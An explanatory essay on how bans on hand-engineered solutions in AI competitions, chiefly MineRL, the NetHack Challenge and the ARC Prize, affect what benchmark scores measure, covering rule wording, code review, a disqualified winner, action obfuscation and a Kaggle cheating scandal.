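# How competition rules against hand-engineered solutions shape what AI benchmarks measure

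## What a score shows when people have built the solution in

An AI benchmark is a set of tasks and a rule for scoring how well a system does them. A competition adds a deadline, a ranking and often a prize. Many competitions also restrict how entrants may reach their score. A common restriction is on hand-engineering, or hardcoding, which means writing knowledge of the particular task into a system, as rules, features, rewards or prompts, instead of having the system learn it or work it out.

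Most of the evidence on how such restrictions work comes from three competitions. Entrants in the MineRL competitions of 2019 and 2020 had to train a program to find a diamond in the video game Minecraft, and were not allowed to script the steps. The NetHack Challenge of 2021 used the much older dungeon game NetHack and accepted any method, scripted or learned. The ARC Prize, which François Chollet and Mike Knoop launched in 2024, rewards systems that solve problems the entrants have not seen before. These are abstract puzzles and, more recently, small games without instructions.

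### The basic terms, in Minecraft

Kevin Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, describes the setting as a loop between an agent (the program that acts) and an environment (the game or simulator it acts in). At each step the environment sends the agent an observation, and the agent sends back an action. *Towards robust and domain agnostic reinforcement learning competitions* (Guss, Milani and colleagues, 2021) describes the observation in the diamond task as a 64-by-64-pixel image from the player's viewpoint, plus a list of what the player is carrying. An action combines turning the view, moving, hitting, placing blocks, crafting and smelting. The observation space is everything the agent can be shown at one step, and the action space is everything it can do.

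The environment also gives the agent numerical rewards. The agent gets 1 point for its first log of wood, 2 for planks, 4 each for a stick and a crafting table, 8 for a wooden pickaxe, 16 for stone, 32 each for a furnace and a stone pickaxe, 64 for iron ore, 128 for an iron ingot, 256 for an iron pickaxe and 1,024 for the diamond. It can earn each reward only once per episode, which is one run from start to end. The agent starts at a random spot with nothing in its inventory, and the episode ends when it dies, gets the diamond or reaches 18,000 steps, which is 15 minutes of play. An entry's score is its average total over 200 episodes.

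The agent's policy is whatever turns its past observations into its next action. Reinforcement learning changes the policy by trial and error so that the expected sum of rewards goes up. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) stresses what is missing here: nothing in the environment tells the learner which action would have been best. Learning algorithms also commonly discount later rewards, so that the quantity to maximise is

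$$G_t = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \dots$$

where $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$ and $\gamma$ is a number between 0 and 1. Murphy's example takes $\gamma = 0.99$, at which a reward of 1 counts for 0.86 if it is 15 steps off. A diamond that is 2,000 steps off, under two minutes of play, would count for about two millionths of a point. Practitioners can pick a $\gamma$ closer to 1, but an agent that flails at random will practically never meet the diamond anyway. Hence the temptation of reward shaping, which means adding hand-chosen rewards that steer the agent towards known steps of the solution.

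Imitation learning starts from records of human play. In its simplest form, the program learns to predict from each recorded observation what the player did next. The MineRL organisers gave entrants more than 60 million recorded pairs of game state and human action for this purpose.

### What goes into the number

A high score may reflect how much the system has learned, but it also reflects whatever the builders wrote into it, the computing they paid for, and anything they or the system already knew about the test.

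*AI Agents That Matter* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2024) describes a clear case of developers building the solution into an agent. WebArena is a benchmark of 812 tasks on working copies of six websites, including Reddit and GitLab. STeP, the agent then at the top of its leaderboard, solved 35.8% of the tasks, over ten percentage points more than the runner-up. Its developers had hardcoded procedures for the specific tasks in the benchmark. To open a Reddit user's profile, for instance, the agent added a fixed ending and the user's name to the site's address. This shortcut fails if the site changes its address scheme, and it doesn't help on sites outside the benchmark.

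Spending on computation can also raise a score. Kapoor and colleagues cite results for AlphaCode, a system that writes programs. Its accuracy rose from close to zero to over 15% with 1,000 attempts at each problem, and to over 30% with a million, though the underlying model had not improved. In games, more computation allows more practice. Guss, Codel and colleagues (2021), in *NeurIPS 2019 Competition*, their plan for the first MineRL contest, wrote that OpenAI Five, which plays the team game Dota 2, trained for more than 11,000 years of play. They complained that the winners of earlier contests often owed their place to massive computation or to highly specific, hand-engineered features.

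A score can also reflect knowledge of the test itself. Kapoor and colleagues point out that a lookup table of answers could in principle score 100% on many agent benchmarks, though anyone reading the code would spot it. Familiarity inside a trained model is much harder to see. When the ARC Prize Foundation tested Google's Gemini 3 on its puzzles, which are grids of numbers standing for colours, the model's written reasoning matched the numbers to the correct colours, although the prompt mentioned neither the benchmark nor the colour code. The foundation's paper *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) treats this as strong evidence that ARC material is well represented in the model. The model could have learned the code without anyone cheating, because the public ARC puzzles have been online since 2019. Its use of the code shows that it was already familiar with the test, but does not on its own show that any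 hidden puzzle leaked.

### Chollet's argument that skill can be bought

The general form of this worry comes from Chollet's 2019 paper "On the Measure of Intelligence", which also introduced the first ARC puzzles. Chollet observed that AI researchers tend to measure progress by comparing machines with people at particular tasks, such as board games and video games. Judging people this way works tolerably well, because someone who plays chess well had to learn it in a limited number of hours, using the same general abilities they use for everything else. Their skill at chess is therefore some evidence of those abilities. A machine's developers don't face these limits. They can "buy" any level of skill at the chosen task by writing in as much prior knowledge as they like or supplying as much training data as they can afford. The skill is real, but it no longer indicates how the system would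 cope with a task nobody had prepared it for.

Chollet proposed to define intelligence instead as skill-acquisition efficiency: how well a system turns what it started with, and what it has been through, into skill at tasks that demand something new. Leaving out the weights for how much each task and each level of skill matters, the contribution of one task is roughly

$$\frac{\text{generalisation difficulty}}{\text{priors} + \text{experience}}$$

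and the full measure averages this over a stated range of tasks. All three terms come from algorithmic information theory, which measures information by the length of the shortest program that produces it. Priors are the share of the solution already present in the system before any training. Experience is the share that the training supplies. Generalisation difficulty is the part of the solution that somebody could not get from the best possible answer to the training situations alone. A diamond-finding script does badly here however many diamonds it finds, because the priors are nearly the whole solution. A system that has trained on close copies of every test item does badly too, since its generalisation difficulty is close to zero.

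No one can compute priors, experience or difficulty exactly, because no general procedure finds the shortest program for a given output. Competition rules are best understood as rough substitutes for computing them. A ban on scripts limits priors, a cap on practice limits experience, and a hidden test of unfamiliar tasks raises difficulty.

*On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a reply to Chollet written as a dialogue, questions whether the broad everyday notion of intelligence reduces to skill-acquisition efficiency, though it grants that such efficiency is one manifestation of intelligence. That seems right, but it matters little for competitions. Whether or not one accepts Chollet's definition, people can still raise a system's score by building the solution in.

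Chollet also distinguished system-centric from developer-aware generalisation. System-centric generalisation is a system's ability to handle situations it has not met before. Developer-aware generalisation is its ability to handle situations that neither it nor its developers have met. Minecraft generates a fresh map for every episode, so any agent that gets wood on a new map has generalised in the system-centric sense, even if it is a script that walks to the nearest trunk and hits it. The script's author knew that every forest would have trunks, so fresh maps will never show that the solution was written by hand. To show that, the organiser has to change something the author relied on.

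### Three things an organiser may want to know

Whether any of this is a defect in a score depends on what the organiser set out to measure.

One possible aim is to find the best system for a task. In that case the whole entry counts, including scripts and hardware, and it doesn't matter which part produced the score. Kapoor and colleagues call the commercial version of this downstream evaluation. A firm choosing a system for a product wants to know how accurate it is on the firm's own task and how many dollars it costs.

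An organiser may instead want to compare learning methods, as in the MineRL competition. The competition then tests the procedure that produced the agent, and the agent's play is only evidence about that procedure. The comparison is fair only if the entrants had similar amounts of computing and data, and if the agents' skill came from the procedure rather than from somebody's knowledge of Minecraft.

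The ARC Prize Foundation ranks commercial models for another reason, to gauge how general a finished model is. The model has already been trained, on data that outsiders cannot inspect, and the ranking is meant to show how it handles problems that nobody prepared it for. *ARC-AGI-3* states that the purpose is not to measure "the amount of human intelligence that went into designing" a system specially for the test. There is no agreed scale for generality, though. The survey *Defining AI Agents* (2026) contrasts a scheme by Morris and colleagues, who sort systems into narrow and general, with one by Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, who find that division too coarse and use five levels.

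Kapoor and colleagues reviewed 17 agent benchmarks and often had to guess how general an agent the designers had in mind, because the designers had not said. They then checked whether each benchmark had a suitable held-out test, meaning tasks or environments that entrants cannot see before they are scored on them. They argue that the broader the claim, the more the held-out material must differ from the public material. New examples are enough for a claim about one fixed task, but a claim about web browsing in general requires web tasks of kinds the developers have not seen. Only 5 of the 17 benchmarks passed, even though the reviewers gave credit to designers who only intended to add such a test. Of the eight benchmarks that seemed to be about a whole domain, one passed.

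### Two entrants with the same score

Two hypothetical teams enter the diamond task, and both average 35 points, the total for reaching every milestone up to and including stone.

The first team trained a small network to find tree trunks in the picture and scripted the rest. The script hits the trunk until there are enough logs, makes planks, sticks, a table and a pickaxe, then digs down. The second team's program trained a network on the human recordings and then let it practise in the game. The team wrote no code specific to Minecraft.

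Now suppose the organiser gives both teams a new game, in which a cook gathers ingredients and combines them into a pie, again with recordings of human play and points for milestones. The first team's agent looks for trunks, finds none and scores 0 until somebody writes a new script. The second team runs its training code again on the new recordings and gets, say, 20. Nobody could have predicted from the two scores of 35 that only the second team's method would transfer to the new game.

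The second team could easily have done worse. Suppose they tried several hundred combinations of network size, learning rate and other settings, and kept the one that happened to work in Minecraft. Their code would then also contain knowledge of Minecraft, in settings that no reviewer would recognise as a rule, and it might score 2 on the cooking game. Whiteson and colleagues described this in 2011 as environment overfitting. *Towards a Standardised Performance Evaluation Protocol for Cooperative MARL* (2022) summarises their definition as a method doing well in one environment but poorly across the range of environments it was meant for.

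The second team's finished network, as opposed to its training code, would do about as badly in the kitchen as the script. An organiser interested in how general finished models are would be right to give both agents no credit.

### The case for letting people build the solution in

Often, the person paying for a system wants a task done and does not care how general the method is. If an engineer knows that a warehouse robot must never cross a yellow line, it would be perverse to make the robot discover this from reward. A written rule needs no training data, and a colleague can read and correct it. Even the MineRL organisers accept this for some fields. In their account of the 2020 contest, Guss and colleagues write that in robotics or self-driving, the solution to the task is worth more than any advance in algorithms that comes out of it. Kapoor and colleagues say that STeP's design makes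 sense for what its developers wanted, which was procedures for fixed tasks known in advance. ARC Prize calls automating most economically valuable work a useful goal but rejects it as a measure of intelligence.

This is a good argument, but it has a limit that also affects applied users. Built-in knowledge helps only while the world stays as the engineer described it, and small failure rates compound over many steps. If a hardcoded step fails 2% of the time and a job needs 30 such steps, the job succeeds about 55% of the time. A buyer who expects STeP to achieve its 35.8% score on websites in general will be disappointed, for the same reason as a researcher who treats that score as a measure of learning.

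The argument is also much weaker for games, because nobody needs a program to get a Minecraft diamond. Guss and colleagues justify their rules by arguing that when a task is artificial, an entry tied to it leaves little that anyone else can use, so the method is the only thing of value the contest could produce.

No entry is ever free of human knowledge. The MineRL organisers supplied 60 million frames of people showing how to play, and their table of milestone rewards lists the steps from log to diamond. An entrant who added a bonus for finding coal would have been doing the same sort of thing without permission. Since a ban on hand-engineering cannot exclude all human knowledge, the organisers have to specify which knowledge an entrant may use and in what form it may enter the program.

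## Written bans on hand-coded behaviour and the code review behind them

The most direct way to keep hand-coded solutions out of a competition is to ban them in the written rules and then review the entrants' code. The MineRL organisers did this every year from 2019 to 2021, always with the diamond task. An agent that collected every milestone reward, from the first log to the diamond, would score 1,571 in an episode.

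A script helps most in this task at the crafting steps. To get a wooden pickaxe, the agent must make a crafting table, put it down, turn to face it and pick the one action that makes the pickaxe. It has to do this only once per episode, so an agent that learns by trial and error rarely sees it work. Kanervisto, Milani and colleagues (2022) point out in *MineRL Diamond 2021 Competition* that a programmer can handle crafting with a single if-then statement. Finding a tree and walking up to it, by contrast, is awkward to program and easier to learn. Among the learned agents in the 2021 final, the share of episodes that reached each milestone fell sharply at the wooden pickaxe. A few lines of crafting code could have let a mediocre learner outscore much better ones.

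### The wording from 2019 to 2021

An entrant copied out the 2019 rules for Agost in *Competition rules*, a thread on the forum of AIcrowd, which hosted the contest. Entrants had to train a model "without relying heavily on human domain knowledge". They could not use a hand-written policy as a component, change the reward with hard-coded functions of the game's state, or write a rule for switching between policies.

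The word "heavily" gave entrants considerable latitude. Milani, Topin and colleagues (2020), in *Retrospective Analysis of the 2019 MineRL Competition on Sample Efficient Reinforcement Learning*, report that all nine of the best teams shortened the list of actions, for instance by removing those that human players hardly ever used. CraftRL, which came fourth, combined basic actions into longer ones and trained a controller to choose among them. Entrants could also reshape what the agent observed, as long as they did not hard-code its decisions from those observations. The organisers allowed all this, but they were not happy with how much effort had gone into shaping the action space.

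AIcrowd's *Challenge Rules* for 2020 dropped the word "heavily" and also barred entrants from specifying actions or sub-policies by hand "in any way". This included combinations of existing actions, such as walking forward for two seconds, or breaking a log and then placing a crafting table. Another clause barred any processing of observations that exploited knowledge of Minecraft. A clause ending "Don't abuse this" still let entrants use publicly available pre-trained models that had not been trained on Minecraft data.

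The organisers also tightened the disclosure rules. In 2019 a team could submit a "closed" entry and publish only an abstract. From 2020 every team had to reveal most of its method, including the source code.

The 2021 rules, again published by AIcrowd, went further on observations. They barred all hard-coded processing except frame-stacking, which means giving the agent several recent images at once. Kanervisto and colleagues add that entrants could not prune or select actions by hand, which is close to what all nine leading teams had done two years earlier. By 2021 the ban applied to only one of two tracks, because the organisers had opened another that allowed any method.

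### What the paired examples have in common

The rules explain the ban mostly through examples, many of them in pairs.

| Part of the system | Allowed | Barred |
|---|---|---|
| Reward | A "curiosity" bonus for reaching states that are new to the agent | A bonus for approaching tree-like objects |
| Choice between policies | A controller that learns when to switch | Switching when the agent holds a certain item |
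| Observations | Acting on every second step, using the last two observations | Running a hand-made edge detector over the image |

A person designed everything in this table, including the allowed items. Someone writes the formula for a curiosity bonus, and presumably chooses it because exploring Minecraft is hard. But the formula doesn't refer to anything specific to Minecraft, so it would run unchanged in the cooking game imagined earlier, where a bonus for approaching trees would be worthless. Similarly, a controller that learns when to switch could learn this again in the cooking game, unlike one that checks for a pickaxe.

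The edge detector doesn't fit this reading, because it finds the borders between light and dark areas in any picture, not only in Minecraft. The 2020 rules prohibited processing specific to Minecraft but gave a standard computer vision tool as an example. The 2021 wording removed this mismatch by banning all hard-coded processing except frame-stacking, but it introduced another. It still permitted rescaling observations to a mean of zero and a variance of one, which is also hard-coded.

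So the organisers were distinguishing knowledge of Minecraft from general knowledge, and also what a person writes from what a program learns. These distinctions mostly coincide, but entrants had to ask the organisers about ideas where they didn't.

### Three designs near the line

jonchuang, in *What is considered an internal reward?*, a thread from the 2019 contest, asked whether an agent could receive a negative reward for dying. The case for allowing it was decent. If a robot starts wrecking things and an experimenter has to step in, it is natural to count that as a bad outcome, and nothing about the idea is peculiar to Minecraft. Brandon Houghton, one of the organisers, said no: entrants could not shape rewards by hand according to what happened in the environment, and that included how the episode ended. He added that the agent should learn to stay alive anyway, because every reward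 in the task is positive and an early death can only lose points.

Other answers in the same thread were more lenient. Entrants could multiply the rewards by a constant or set some of them to zero, as long as the change did not depend on the agent's situation. The organisers also let one entrant use recordings of people making an iron pickaxe and delete the signal that marked the task as finished, so that the agent would not learn to stop once it had the pickaxe. That edit relies on knowing that the diamond comes after the iron pickaxe, which is arguably more specific to Minecraft than knowing that death is bad.

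In a second borderline case, an entrant proposed to derive rules from the human recordings by supervised learning and then freeze them while the agent practised. The organisers asked for details and warned that even learned numbers can count as hard-coding if they serve to fix a policy or a controller. The warning is aimed at entrants who disguise a number they chose as one the program learned. For example, an entrant who wants the agent to stop chopping wood at six logs could avoid writing the number 6 by computing a statistic of the recordings that they know will equal 6. A reviewer could catch this only by guessing at the motive, since an honest entrant might compute the same statistic.

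The third design used the rewards to track progress. Each milestone gives its reward only once, so the running total shows almost exactly what the agent has made so far. A total of 19, for example, means that it has just got its wooden pickaxe. Entrants could not switch policies according to the inventory, but the total gives nearly the same information. AIcrowd's *About the NeurIPS 2019 : MineRL Competition* (2019), an index of forum threads, lists a question about this from October 2019. The next year, michael-tanaka raised it again in *Division of datasets based on reward*, proposing to divide the human recordings by reward, train one sub-agent on each part and let a master agent switch between them.

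Houghton replied that entrants could use reward when learning from the recordings, but that this plan sounded like a hard-coded controller because a person would be setting the reward thresholds. He suggested training a controller that sees only the reward and chooses among a fixed number of policies. An entrant then asked him whether splitting the recordings with if-then rules was prohibited, but the thread ends without an answer.

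Several of the 2020 finalists had built something of this kind. According to Guss and colleagues, the team HelloWorld divided each episode into stages by accumulated reward, trained one policy per stage and trained another policy to choose among them. Apart from the division into stages, this is close to what Houghton had recommended. MajiManji turned the accumulated reward into a label and used the label to select the policy, which sounds closer to what he had advised against. Both teams stayed in the ranking, in second and sixth place. In 2021 the team JBR_HSE avoided the issue by cutting every recording into equal stretches of time and training a policy on each. It came fourth, with 10.33 points.

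### From reading the code to removing a team

In 2021, the teams in the restricted track handed in their training code at the end of the first round. The organisers read the code of the highest-scoring entries, both the part that trained the agent and the part that ran it. If they were unsure whether something broke the rules, they asked the team to explain. If they found a violation, the team could appeal. If the appeal failed, the organisers removed the entry and moved down the ranking until they had filled the 15 places in the final. They read the finalists' code again in the second round.

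The 2020 rules tied the appeal to the results of retraining instead. The organisers retrained the leading entries themselves and contacted a team if the retrained agent's scores did not match those of the agent it had submitted.

Organisers still commonly review the code only of entries near the top of the ranking. Under the rules in *The FrontierOR Challenge* (2026), a contest in designing algorithms for operations research, the organisers do not check all software packages automatically but may audit entries that are eligible for a prize. The plan in *AIMO Interpretability Challenge* (2026) likewise puts compliance checks after the deadline. This is sensible if the aim is to give the prize to the right team, but it makes the whole table of scores less useful as data, because the lower half may contain an unknown number of violations that nobody looked for.

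Organisers limit how much code they read because reading it is slow. Entrants made more than 540 submissions in the first round of 2019. The rules committee read only the best one from each team, and Milani and colleagues report that this still took more hours than they had expected. They contrast this review with checking the numerical limits. In the 2019 final, an entry could use at most 8 million steps of the game and 144 hours of training, and a computer can count both and stop the run. Domain knowledge can't be counted this way, so a person has to work out what each piece of code is for and decide whether its purpose depends on Minecraft.

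The ban also caused difficulties before anyone submitted an entry. Entrants asked many questions about it through several channels, often repeating the same ones, and the full answers weren't collected in one place. For 2020 the organisers set up a list of official answers that overrode anything they had told people informally, for example by email. This made the answers easier to find, but some entrants were still unsure in the last weeks of 2020 whether their design was allowed, as the thread on reward thresholds shows.

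### The disqualified winner of 2020

In the 2020 results that Guss and colleagues published, the team cit-ec.de came first with 72.51 points, ahead of HelloWorld with 39.55. The winning method, as described, looks like just what the organisers had hoped for. The team trained a network to mark the parts of an image associated with high expected reward, and it learned to outline tree trunks without labelled examples.

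In a footnote to the following year's results, Kanervisto and colleagues report that the organisers retroactively disqualified the original 2020 winner, the team with over 70 points, for breaking the rules. They do not name the rule, and the organisers do not appear to have published it elsewhere. The team may have hand-coded behaviour, but it may equally have used forbidden data or extra practice, or broken some other rule, so the case is poor evidence about how often entrants hardcode. The disqualification also does not show that the published method was a sham.

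The case is better evidence about the checks, because the organisers had trained this entry themselves, from scratch, in an altered version of the game, and still announced the result before they found the problem. The team's score had jumped from 6.40 points in the first round to 72.51 in the second, but a large jump is little more than a reason to look at the code again. The team had meanwhile moved from the track that allowed only human recordings to the one that also allowed practice in the game, and HelloWorld's score had also doubled between the rounds.

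The seven teams that scored anything in the 2020 final had 147.76 points in total, almost half of them from the disqualified entry. Guss and colleagues had presented the results as a sign that entries were general and reproducible. After the correction, only the other six entries can support that conclusion. The highest valid score is HelloWorld's 39.55, slightly more than the 35 points an agent would get for reaching stone in every episode.

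The apparent progress from 2020 to 2021 also changes. The best 2021 entry under the same kind of rules, from the team X3, scored 76.97. That is 6% higher than the original 2020 winner's score, but nearly double HelloWorld's. Readers who rely only on the earlier paper for the 2020 figures will therefore badly misjudge the progress.

### Answers hidden in working code

The MineRL reviewers could assume that most violations would be visible to someone who read the code. In a contest on Kaggle, Google's platform for machine-learning competitions, an entrant set out to deceive that reader. The details come mainly from Vice's *Data Science Community Rocked by Pet Adoption Contest Cheating Scandal*. PetFinder.my, a Malaysian animal-welfare site, had asked for programs that predict from an animal's profile how quickly somebody will adopt it, and wanted to use the winning entries to help shelters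 write better profiles. The team BestPetting won the $10,000 first prize with a score of 0.912 out of 1.

BestPetting had obtained the answers to the hidden test, probably by scraping them from the web. The team did not leave them lying in a file. DataRobot, a software company, describes how the answers sat inside what looked like a random identifier for each row of data. The code that decoded them ran through layers of functions with dull names such as "get_dict" and "process". According to PetFinder.my's founder, Andy Koh, the team used only some of the answers, to keep the score "realistic". (Vice puts the share at one pet in ten, which is hard to square with the size of the effect: without the cheat, the entry would have scored about 0.43 and come roughly 100th.)

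The fraud came to light nine months after the contest closed, through an attempt to reuse the code rather than an audit. Benjamin Minixhofer, who had placed sixth while still at school, had volunteered to help build the winning programs into PetFinder.my's website. To do that, he had to understand how the code handled data from new animals, for which no answers existed. A reviewer checking for violations can stop once every function looks plausible, but someone reusing a program has to make it work on new data, and a program that depends on stolen answers won't work there.

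As a remedy, Minixhofer proposed making every winning solution public. Kaggle's rules required winners to put their code under an open-source licence but not to publish it, although many people thought publication was required. MineRL had a stronger rule, requiring open entries. Making code public lets more people read it for longer, and some will try to build on it, but a contest gains little from publication if nobody bothers to reuse its entries.

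Stealing answers is a different offence from hand-engineering, but a determined entrant could hide a Minecraft script in the same way. Code review is good at catching what people write openly, such as an if-statement that checks for a pickaxe, a bonus for brown pixels or an edge detector. It probably also catches most honest mistakes, which may well account for most violations, given how many entrants were unsure what the rules meant.

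Code review also fails if the reviewed code is not the code that produced the agent. *The MineRL BASALT Competition on Learning from Human Feedback* (2021) describes a plan to address this in BASALT, a sister contest in which human judges rated Minecraft agents. A team might break the rules while building its agent and then submit a separate, clean training program. The organisers therefore intended to run the training code of the top entries and check that the resulting agents behaved like the submitted ones. The rerun would be used only to detect cheating, and the scores of the submitted agents would still decide the winners.

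Even a successful rerun cannot detect one kind of violation. A team could use forbidden information from inside the simulator to find the best settings, then write only those settings into its program. The program would train the same agent every time, and a reviewer who saw a learning rate of 0.0003 could not tell whether it came from a textbook, a fair search or the forbidden information.

Entrants can also build knowledge of the task into the overall design of their system without breaking a rule. Guss and colleagues concede that entrants knew how Minecraft works and chose their algorithms accordingly, most visibly by favouring hierarchical methods, which split a long task into stages. A reviewer cannot reasonably object to these methods, since they are useful in many other tasks.

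After the 2019 contest, Milani and colleagues planned to remove the readable labels from the agent's actions instead of relying on more code review. An entrant who wanted to write "craft a pickaxe now" would then not know which action to use.

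## Disguising what the agent sees and does

The MineRL organisers carried out this plan in 2020 by replacing the names of items and actions with lists of numbers that have no readable meaning. This is known as obfuscation, and they kept it for the restricted track in 2021.

The organisers had already tried a milder disguise in the 2019 final, when they retrained the entries in a version of Minecraft with new textures and altered actions. Guss and colleagues report that entrants still used small hand-shaped sub-policies, each covering a short stretch of the task, that depended on what the items and actions meant. According to the plan for the 2020 contest, *NeurIPS 2020 Competition* (Guss, Ynocente Castro and colleagues, 2021), one reason was that the organisers' new labels for the evaluation still carried meaning.

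### From item names to 64 numbers

*SEIHAI* (Mao, Wang and colleagues, 2021), the team HelloWorld's own account, shows both versions. In the readable version, the observation gives a count for each item by name, such as "log" or "coal", and an action has a field called "craft" that accepts values such as planks, stick or torch. The competition version leaves only the picture unchanged. It replaces the whole inventory with a single field called "vector" and the whole action with another, each holding 64 numbers.

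Two pairs of neural networks do the conversion, one for observations and one for actions. In each pair, the encoder turns an original observation or action into 64 numbers, and the decoder turns 64 numbers back into an original. The agent sees the inventory only in encoded form. When it acts, it outputs 64 numbers, and the decoder converts these into movements or crafting commands.

Let $X$ be the set of possible originals (all actions, say) and $Z$ the box of all lists of 64 numbers between −1 and 1. With $g_\theta$ for the encoder and $f_\theta$ for the decoder, Guss and colleagues trained the networks' weights $\theta$ to minimise

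$$L_X(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim P_X}\big[d_X(f_\theta(g_\theta(y)), y) + \text{Hinge}(g_\theta(y), Z)\big] + \mathbb{E}_{z \sim \text{Unif}(Z)}\big[\text{Hinge}(f_\theta(z), X)\big]$$

where $\mathbb{E}$ stands for an average, $y$ is a randomly drawn original and $z$ is a random point in the box.

The term with $d_X$ is the reconstruction error, which measures how much an action changes when it is encoded and then decoded. It uses the squared difference for quantities such as a turning angle, and cross-entropy, a standard measure of misclassification, for choices such as what to craft. If the error is close to zero, different actions have different codes, and the agent can still do everything the game allows. The organisers got it down to $10^{-12}$ or less.

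The hinge penalties are zero inside the permitted set and grow in proportion to the distance outside it. For the box, the penalty is the sum of $\max(|z_i| - 1, 0)$ over the 64 coordinates, so a coordinate of 1.3 adds 0.3. The penalty on $g_\theta(y)$ keeps the codes inside the box, so entrants know what range of numbers to expect. The penalty on $f_\theta(z)$ is meant to make every point in the box decode to something the game accepts, so that an agent that outputs random numbers still makes legal moves. Both properties hold only approximately, since training pushes the penalties towards zero but may not reach it. Mao and colleagues report that the action numbers in the released version ran from −1.049 to 1.049.

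The disguise has to come from the randomness of the networks, because nothing in the formula rewards unreadability. An encoder that gave every crafting command its own coordinate could satisfy the formula, and entrants would soon work out which coordinate was which.

### One rule under three encodings

Suppose an entrant wants the agent to make planks as soon as it has wood. In the readable version, this takes one line: if the count for "log" is at least 1, set "craft" to "planks".

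Once the game is encoded, holding one log might become (0.31, −0.72, 0.05) and crafting planks might become (−0.44, 0.18, 0.90). These numbers are invented, and a real code has 64 of them instead of three. The entrant can no longer write the rule from the game's documentation, but can still find the codes by sending actions to the game and watching the screen, or by searching the human recordings for the action just before a reward of 2 points, which only planks give. The entrant could then write "if the observation is close to (0.31, −0.72, 0.05), output (−0.44, 0.18, 0.90)". This would work in the first round but break the competition's rules, since AIcrowd listed any attempt to bypass the obfuscation as a violation. A reviewer who found 64 unexplained constants would have good reason to ask about them.

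For the final round, the organisers changed the encoding of both observations and actions. Holding a log might now be encoded as (−0.60, 0.11, 0.83), and crafting planks as (0.27, 0.95, −0.08). The observation that triggers the entrant's rule may never occur, and if it does, the decoder may turn the rule's output into a step to the left. In principle, the change doesn't disadvantage a program that learns from the recordings, because the organisers supply the recordings in the new encoding and train the program from scratch.

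An entrant could also get around re-encoding by writing a program that searches the recordings for the action that precedes the 2-point reward, then plays that action once the agent has its first point. The program would contain no codes and would find the right ones after any re-encoding. This would work because the organisers disguised the items and actions but left the rewards readable, and each reward marks a known step towards the diamond. The organisers therefore still needed the written ban on hand-made switching.

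### How entrants rebuilt a list of actions

Honest entrants had a more immediate problem, because each action was now a point in a 64-dimensional space and the learning algorithms they knew worked best with a small set of possible actions. Mao and colleagues tried DDPG, a common algorithm for continuous actions, but found the results unsatisfactory.

Most of the leading teams used k-means clustering, which the organisers themselves had recommended. The method places a chosen number of centres among the recorded human actions, assigns each action to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the average of its group and repeats until the centres settle. The agent then picks its actions from these centres. The organisers' sample entries used k-means too, as does a tutorial in the software's documentation, MineRL's *K-means exploration*, which reduces the recordings of tree-chopping to about 30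 actions. The tutorial notes that an agent choosing among them at random already explores more sensibly than one that outputs random vectors.

Clustering preserves the actions people take often, so a rare crafting action may well be grouped with other actions. The team michal_opanowicz used 120 clusters and NoActionWasted used 150, because with fewer, some rare but important actions had no cluster of their own. Even common movements could be lost. In the forum post *Obfuscated actions + KMeans analysis*, karolisram (2021) noted that some agents had no action for looking up.

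Teams found cleverer ways to keep the rare actions. MajiManji listed "necessary" actions, which occur only a few times in total but appear in most episodes, and had the agent occasionally try one at random. HelloWorld sorted the recorded actions by whether the encoded inventory changed afterwards, then divided each group into 30 clusters. Actions that change the inventory are mostly chopping, digging and crafting, so the team recovered a good part of the missing labels without decoding anything.

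Many teams also split the task into stages, often by accumulated reward. Rabbits used ten stages and a network that predicted the current one from the encoded inventory. HelloWorld had five sub-agents, which Mao and colleagues call ChopTree, CraftWoodenPickaxe, DigStone, CraftStonePickaxe and RandomSearch. They write that the rules forbade switching between these directly on reward, and that doing so would have failed anyway, because the first log brings a reward but a wooden pickaxe needs at least three logs. Instead, they trained a scheduler to choose among the sub-agents, using recordings cut into stages. One cut falls where the player has enough logs for everything up to the stone pickaxe. The program derived this number from recordings that give a reward for every log, so it could count logs without reading the inventory. The organisers allowed this.

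Dividing the task into stages and clustering the actions within each made crafting almost trivial. *JueWu-MC* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2021) describes the method of X3, the 2021 winner, which clustered the human actions separately for each of seven stages. In the stage for the furnace and the stone pickaxe, three clusters were enough, and an agent that picked among them at random did about as well as one trained to imitate people. It completed the stage in 87% of the episodes that reached it. HelloWorld's agent for the same stage also chose at random and succeeded 84.7% of the time, so any skill these agents had at this stage came from how the data was prepared.

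Most of these components are general when taken one at a time, but the combination seems to rely on knowledge of Minecraft. K-means would run unchanged on the cooking game imagined earlier, as would MajiManji's search for rare but universal actions. Cutting by reward would work in any game whose milestones come in a fixed order. But HelloWorld's agent for the wooden pickaxe ignores the picture, because in Minecraft the inventory is enough to determine what it can craft. The same agent would fail in a cooking game where the cook has to see whether the oven is lit. The team also chose a different learning algorithm for each stage after trying them out in Minecraft. Mao and colleagues call their method domain-agnostic, but their conclusion also says that they divided the task on the basis of "human priors", which seems more accurate.

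### How far the scores fell

The disguise coincided with a sharp drop in scores, and the drop is larger once the disqualified winner of 2020 is taken out.

| | 2019 | 2020, as published | 2020, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of the top nine, first round | 31.77 | 8.13 | about 7.8 |
| Average of the top nine, final round | 25.84 | 16.42 | 8.36 |
| Best score, final round | 61.61 | 72.51 | 39.55 |

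Only seven teams scored in the 2020 final, so the published average includes two zeros and the corrected average includes three. Leaving out the zeros makes little difference to the comparison, since the six valid scores average 12.54, against 33.62 for the six best teams of 2019. In the published figures, the best team of 2020 beat the best of 2019 despite the disguise, but in the corrected figures the best 2020 score is about a third lower than the best of 2019.

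Other changes may have contributed to the drop, so it can't all be attributed to the encoding. The 2020 rules also stopped entrants from choosing actions by hand, a ban that would have been possible with readable labels too. Training time fell from six days to four, and the organisers altered the game's dynamics for the final. Submissions fell from 662 to 513, which the organisers believe the pandemic helped to cause. The 2020 ranking also includes teams that learned from recordings alone, without practising in the game. Other changes worked in the entrants' favour, since twice as many teams took part and they could start from the published code of the 2019 leaders.

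The encoding may also have lowered scores for a reason unrelated to hand-engineering. In the readable version, jumping, attacking and moving forward are separate switches, so a network can learn about each one individually. The encoder mixes them into 64 numbers, which the network has to separate before it can learn anything about Minecraft. This makes learning harder even for a method with no hand-engineering. The 2021 results suggest that the handicap was not overwhelming, since X3 scored 76.97 under the same kind of disguise, well above the best 2019 entry. But the runner-up scored only 22.97. To separate the encoding's effect on learning from its effect on hand-engineering, the organisers would have had to run the same programs with and without it, under otherwise identical rules.

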